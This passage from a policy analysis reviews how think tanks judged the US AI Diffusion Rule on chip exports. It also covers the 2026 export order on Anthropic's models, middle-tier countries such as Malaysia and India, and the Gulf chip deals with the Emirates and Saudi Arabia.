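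The panel also called for more cooperation with trusted partners such as Japan, South Korea and members of the European Union. The rule suited this goal better for Japan and South Korea, which were both in the top tier, than for the EU, where only ten of the 27 members were. A joint export policy with the EU would have been awkward while the US capped chip sales to Poland but not to Germany.

### Kerry on allies and the Anthropic order

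A year later, the United States did cut allies off from American AI, but by other means. On June 12, 2026, the Trump administration issued an export control directive barring foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models made by the American developer Anthropic. Officials worried about Mythos's ability to find and exploit security flaws. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) recounts the events. The ban extended to foreign employees of American companies, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone a day later. On June 26, the company said the government would let a selected group of American firms and agencies use Mythos. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30, and Fable was available worldwide the next day.

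Cameron Kerry, a distinguished visiting fellow at Brookings, criticised the order on July 1 in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026). He does not discuss the AI Diffusion Rule there, but his argument resembles Villasenor's warning that countries denied American technology will look for alternatives. The administration wanted other countries to adopt American AI, from chips to applications. Kerry argues that they will hesitate if Washington can suddenly withdraw it, and that treating allies as adversaries encourages them to respond in kind. He had warned in Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) that selling American AI as an all-or-nothing package would increase fears of dependence.

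The 2026 order was harsher towards allies than the AI Diffusion Rule would have been. Under the rule, a German engineer could have used both models over the internet, and a German company could have held their weights if it met the security conditions. The order stopped both. Chege was right to fear that Washington would tighten access to models, though it did not happen in the way she described. The order is also a reason to doubt Kraprayoon's preference for computing hosted abroad, because a country that rents computing can lose access overnight.

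Kerry's evidence of a backlash is mixed. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cutoff "another wake-up call" for Europe. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost the offer within days, which gave it particular reason to be annoyed. But Kerry also cites some 135 government-funded "sovereign AI" projects in 46 countries as of 2026. Countries do not set up projects on that scale in under three weeks, so most of them must have had other causes.

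He draws a longer comparison with 2013, when he was acting secretary of commerce and Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people elsewhere. European leaders called for European data centres and a "European internet", and the EU's highest court later struck down two agreements on sending data to the United States. Kerry concludes that distrust lasts long after a government changes its policy. Yet thirteen years later, Europe is still trying to reduce its dependence on American technology companies. He wants Washington to repair the damage by involving allies in safety reviews of the most advanced models, and Congress to replace sudden orders with a settled law on how the government reviews those models.

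## How other think tanks judged the rule

Most of the other think tanks that assessed the AI Diffusion Rule in the first half of 2025 wanted to fix it, while Villasenor wanted to shelve it. Much of the disagreement was about how soon China could export AI chips in large numbers, because a country that resented the caps could switch suppliers only if another supplier had chips to sell.

### Protecting the American lead or shrinking the market

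The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) came closest to Villasenor's view. Its vice-president Daniel Castro argued on January 13, 2025, that the rule pressed countries to choose between the United States and China. He said many might choose China because "only one country is threatening to cut them off". Their spending on chips would then fund Chinese research instead of American.

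Castro also complained that the control on model weights burdened American makers of closed models while foreign rivals could turn to open ones. But the rule already exempted closed models no more capable than the best open one, which addressed most of this complaint.

RAND published a more favourable analysis the next day. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) treats computing power as Washington's means of shaping the spread of AI. Kevin Frazier then interviewed Heim and Janet Egan of CNAS for a *Lawfare* podcast made in cooperation with Brookings, *Janet Egan and Lennart Heim on the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). On the podcast, Heim said that Huawei's best AI chip was at least four years behind Nvidia's and had worse software. In a database of about 800 AI models, the hardware was known for about 250, of which two had been trained on Huawei chips.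 A colleague who searched for data centres using Chinese AI chips outside China had found few.

Other estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 are well above the 200,000 AI chips in the testimony that Miller cited. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* puts the figure at about 400,000. Barath Harithas of CSIS, writing in February 2025, used the chip research firm SemiAnalysis's projection of 1.8 million by the end of the year. Even that was an eighth of the 14.3 million AI chips the same firm expected American companies to have running in the United States, and China had unmet demand of its own. Castro's warning therefore gave little reason for concern in 2025. Heim did not claim that this would last, and said someone should recheck the evidence every year.

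Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, interviewed in January 2025 for ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, thought the caps would cost American chipmakers money because Western countries were too short of data centres for Nvidia to redirect every blocked order to them. In the same interview, Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, suggested watching what the companies told their shareholders, since some had called earlier controls catastrophic in public and later reported no effect.

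Patel's point looks weaker for 2026. CNAS described chip production that year as a binding constraint on building AI data centres, so chips blocked in one country would soon be sold in another. According to CEPA's *Mideast AI Bonanza Risks Undercutting US Chip Controls*, Senate Democrats used the same logic to oppose chip sales to the Gulf, saying the sales would deprive American developers of chips.

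CNAS supported the rule's security aims. On April 29, 2025, Janet Egan and Spencer Michaels wrote in CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* that the rule, despite its risks, could help preserve the American lead. They warned that even short pauses in controls "could open the floodgates for chip stockpiling and smuggling". BIS announced two weeks later that it would not enforce the rule, and a replacement took eighteen months.

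That interval is a poor test of the warning because the caps had never applied, so smugglers in most countries faced the same controls before and after the announcement. BIS named five countries as high diversion risks in November 2026, but Malaysia and Thailand already had reputations as smuggling centres in early May 2025.

CNAS also wanted any revision to match what BIS could enforce. Egan had told Frazier that the rule greatly increased the agency's work when it was already short of money. Heim thought the rule would also reduce some work, because Microsoft had needed a licence for every shipment to the United Arab Emirates, whereas a single UVEU approval would have covered most of the world. Egan and Heim could both be right, because the rule replaced many decisions about shipments with fewer but larger decisions about companies, then added the work of checking that those companies kept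 their promises.

### Partners in the middle tier

For most middle-tier countries, the caps were too high to matter. Heim said that almost nobody there had planned a cluster of 100,000 chips, which would cost billions of dollars. The exceptions were countries that had invested heavily in data centres, and Harithas ranked Malaysia as the biggest loser. Malaysian data centres drew about 100 megawatts of power in 2023, and SemiAnalysis projected 3.5 gigawatts by 2027. Oracle alone planned to invest $6.5 billion there, which would probably have taken the company over the 7% limit for a single country.

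Much of this capacity was for Chinese customers. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts in Malaysia by 2027, and another operator was building 415 megawatts more, much of it also for ByteDance. BIS wrote the rule partly to stop Chinese companies from getting computing power this way. Some of Malaysia's loss would have served that purpose, though the caps would also have affected its other customers.

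India, second on Harithas's list, had about 3 gigawatts planned and relied more on American cloud companies, which gave it some protection. But the industrialist Mukesh Ambani had announced a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat. Just Security's figures for a similar project in Abu Dhabi imply that a campus that size could hold about 1.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, while India's whole default allocation through 2027 was about 22,000. The rule was also at odds with American diplomacy. Bean points out in *Trump's Reversal on AI Diffusion Controls Raises New Questions* that the two governments had agreed in February 2025 to speed up the building of AI data centres in India.

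The rule mattered to Poland, Switzerland and Israel more for their status than for their access to chips. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members were in the middle tier, including Poland and the Baltic states, which Harithas expected to resent their placement "bitterly". He guessed that US officials doubted some allies' ability to police re-exports. Jack Burnham objected on more practical grounds in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025), arguing that the rule's rigidity would have held back allies' own AI industries.

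Egan and Heim disagreed about how much the resentment mattered. Heim stressed that few countries would notice a practical difference. Egan replied that perception matters when one government tells others that it will decide the future of AI. But she doubted offended countries would pay for an independent supply of AI chips, since the United States and its partners had talked for eight or nine years about relying less on China for critical minerals and had done little. She expected the loss of trust to hurt other American technology more.

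For the Gulf states, by contrast, the rule relaxed an existing restriction. Since October 2023 they had needed a licence for every shipment of advanced AI chips, and the middle tier gave them new routes to obtain chips. Harithas thought the Emirates in particular would welcome the rule, although Villasenor had named them among the countries that the caps might drive away.

Harithas feared that middle-tier countries would use up their allocations and then begin to invest in an adequate alternative, a slower process than switching to Huawei. They might design specialised chips for narrow industrial tasks, or build on RISC-V, a free chip architecture that no American company controls. He called this a "Third Way" but admitted that RISC-V was not ready for it.

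In the meantime, the rule would have tied these countries more closely to American companies. An owner of a half-built data centre has loans to repay and can't wait long for NVEU approval. Harithas expected such owners to lease their buildings to American cloud companies that already had permission to install chips. Customers would then build their software around those companies' services and find it expensive to leave. He thought the arrangement would last only while leaving cost more than complying, alternative chips stayed inefficient and China's AI industry developed slowly.

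He probably overstates how fast the caps would have tightened. He calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 13,200 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, and perhaps 6,400 of whatever chip is current in 2027. But the total computing power is the same in each case, so a country would fall behind the leading laboratories but could still run everything it could run before.

Harithas's other worry was that developers would turn to open models, though he saw a problem with the incentive to publish weights. Few middle-tier developers own enough chips to train a model above the threshold, and a company that rents out computing power might refuse to serve them because it can't be sure they will publish the weights afterwards. He thought developers were more likely to build on efficient open models from China. Even American companies, which face no cap on their chips, have since done so. Price and quality seem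 to be reason enough, and both still apply now that the rule has been dropped.

### Proposals for a replacement

The Carnegie Endowment's first commentary, published on January 13, 2025, called much of the rule's conceptual basis sound but raised concerns about its complexity. In May, Carnegie's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, described the rule as a compromise between three goals: keeping the largest clusters and best models in the United States and allied countries (control), letting most other sales go ahead (promotion), and offering chips in return for security measures and distance from China (leverage).

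They argue that none of these approaches would work alone. A near-monopoly on chips would offend Japan and the Netherlands, whose help Washington needs to keep chipmaking machines out of China. Free sales to everyone outside the embargoed countries would let smuggling continue and send data centres to states with cheap power and different interests. Negotiating separate bargains with dozens of governments would overwhelm officials. So they recommend keeping the tiers and fixing their faults.

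| Author and date | Judgment of the rule | Preferred next step |
|---|---|---|
| Castro, ITIF, January 2025 | Pushes partners towards China | Expand market access for American chips |
| Heim, RAND, January 2025 | Affects few countries, but the top tier is too rigid | Review it regularly and set conditions for joining the top tier |
| Villasenor, Brookings, January 2025 | Will weaken the American lead | Shelve it and start afresh |
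| Harithas, CSIS, February 2025 | Locks countries in for now and drives them away later | Add an upper middle tier with larger allocations |
| Egan and Michaels, CNAS, April 2025 | Right security aims, but complex and worrying to partners | Keep limits on the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and allow easy small orders |
| Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, May 2025 | Sound structure with several mistakes | Keep the tiers and enlarge the top one |
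| Burnham, FDD, May 2025 | Too rigid, but useful against diversion | Sell freely to buyers that adopt security measures |

The Carnegie proposal would have moved Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Iceland and the rest of the EU into the top tier, and given India a larger allocation. It would also have dropped the 7% limit on approved companies, which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought added little security beyond the 25% limit. These changes would address many of Villasenor's complaints while keeping the tier system.

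Their version was stricter in one respect. It would have cut the small-order exception from about 1,700 H100s a year to about 300, because a buyer could set up several shell companies and use a full quota for each. The limit would then have doubled every year for three years, reaching 2,400. Compared with a fixed limit of 1,700, small buyers could have bought fewer chips at first but more by the end of the three years.

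Burnham's plan replaces fixed country lists with conditions. A country that screened foreign investment, aligned its export controls with Washington's and protected its research could buy chips freely. This is fairer to Poland than a list that gives it no way to move up, and it resembles what Heim wanted for the top tier. But Burnham also asks for alignment with American foreign policy interests, which no country can prove by passing a law. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy was tougher on allies. Its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework for Artificial Intelligence* proposes strict import limits even for allies that fail to uphold American controls, along with technology that verifies where chips are.

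Villasenor shared Castro's fear of lost markets and Harithas's expectation that shortages would drive countries to find substitutes. He and the Carnegie authors both thought the rule was too restrictive toward India. He went further than most by proposing to discard the tiers, caps and approvals together. Castro went at least as far, calling the earlier chip controls misguided too. The others all wanted some successor that still covered third countries.

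The gap was narrower in practice. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy called a temporary return to the pre-2025 controls "far from the worst outcome", as long as the older licence requirements for the Gulf and Central Asia stayed. They predicted that smugglers would then move to new countries, perhaps in Asia or Latin America, and that BIS would have to extend its controls there. The interim rule of November 2026 fits this forecast. It added Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries to the older list.

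CNAS changed its emphasis after the rescission announcement. In July 2025, Egan argued in *Global Compute and National Security* that Washington should promote American AI abroad as well as protect it, through tailored partnerships with countries such as India and Brazil. She still wanted safeguards to keep the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in computing power. By then, President Trump had promised both countries large numbers of chips.

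### The Gulf deals

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the Emirates in the days after BIS announced it would drop the rule. According to media reports summarised by Just Security, the United States would let the Emirates buy 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth would go to G42, the state-backed Emirati AI company, and the rest to American companies operating there. A 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi could eventually hold 2.5 million Nvidia B200 chips. Saudi Arabia would get about 1 gigawatt of computing power, starting with 18,000 chips.

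These plans support Villasenor's belief that middle-tier countries wanted very large clusters. Within two years, G42's share would have exceeded the rule's 2027 limit for a single NVEU company if it had consisted of B200s.

*Trump's AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*, a June 2025 column from the Council on Foreign Relations, treats the Gulf deals as a real-time test of the critics' argument that caps would stifle American innovation and push countries towards Chinese technology. It leaves open whether selling more chips will tie the buyers to the United States or let the chips fall into the wrong hands.

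The deals are weak evidence for or against the claim about Chinese technology, because the Emirates made them after the caps were gone. The country's behaviour under the earlier licence requirement is better evidence. G42 removed its Huawei equipment and gave up Chinese investments to get Nvidia chips and a partnership with Microsoft, announced in 2024. The restriction had moved a rich swing state towards the United States, as Heim and the Carnegie authors would expect, although China had few chips to offer at the time. The negotiations took months and frustrated everyone involved.

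Deliveries after May 2025 were also slow. The 2023 licence requirement still applied, and according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), the Commerce Department approved nothing on the promised scale until November 2025, when it authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and Humain, a Saudi company. At CSIS's conversion rates, those chips are equivalent to roughly 80,000 to 130,000 H100s, depending on the Blackwell model. Under the abandoned rule, G42 alone could have held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s by the end of 2025 if it had won NVEU approval. Only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026.

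By then Iranian missiles and drones had struck data centres in Bahrain and the Emirates, and Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since March. Just Security calculates that even modest wartime delays and insurance costs would make a data centre in the Emirates less profitable than one in the United States. The Gulf had not leapt ahead as CNAS feared, but the war makes it hard to know whether it would have in peacetime.

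In July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the Emirates into the same export category as close American allies. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, no longer need licences for AI chips. The department cited the country's help against Iran and its investments in the United States. Just Security found no new security commitments and no visible concessions on China, although Emirati officials had reportedly promised that G42 would become a mostly American-owned company.

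Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had predicted that case-by-case bargaining would lead to either a logjam or lopsided deals. The Emirates first faced a logjam and then, if Just Security is right about the terms, got a lopsided deal. Saudi Arabia and Israel now have a reason to ask for the same treatment. The change also ended the licence conditions that had limited Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centres. BIS restored part of that protection four months later by requiring licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies.
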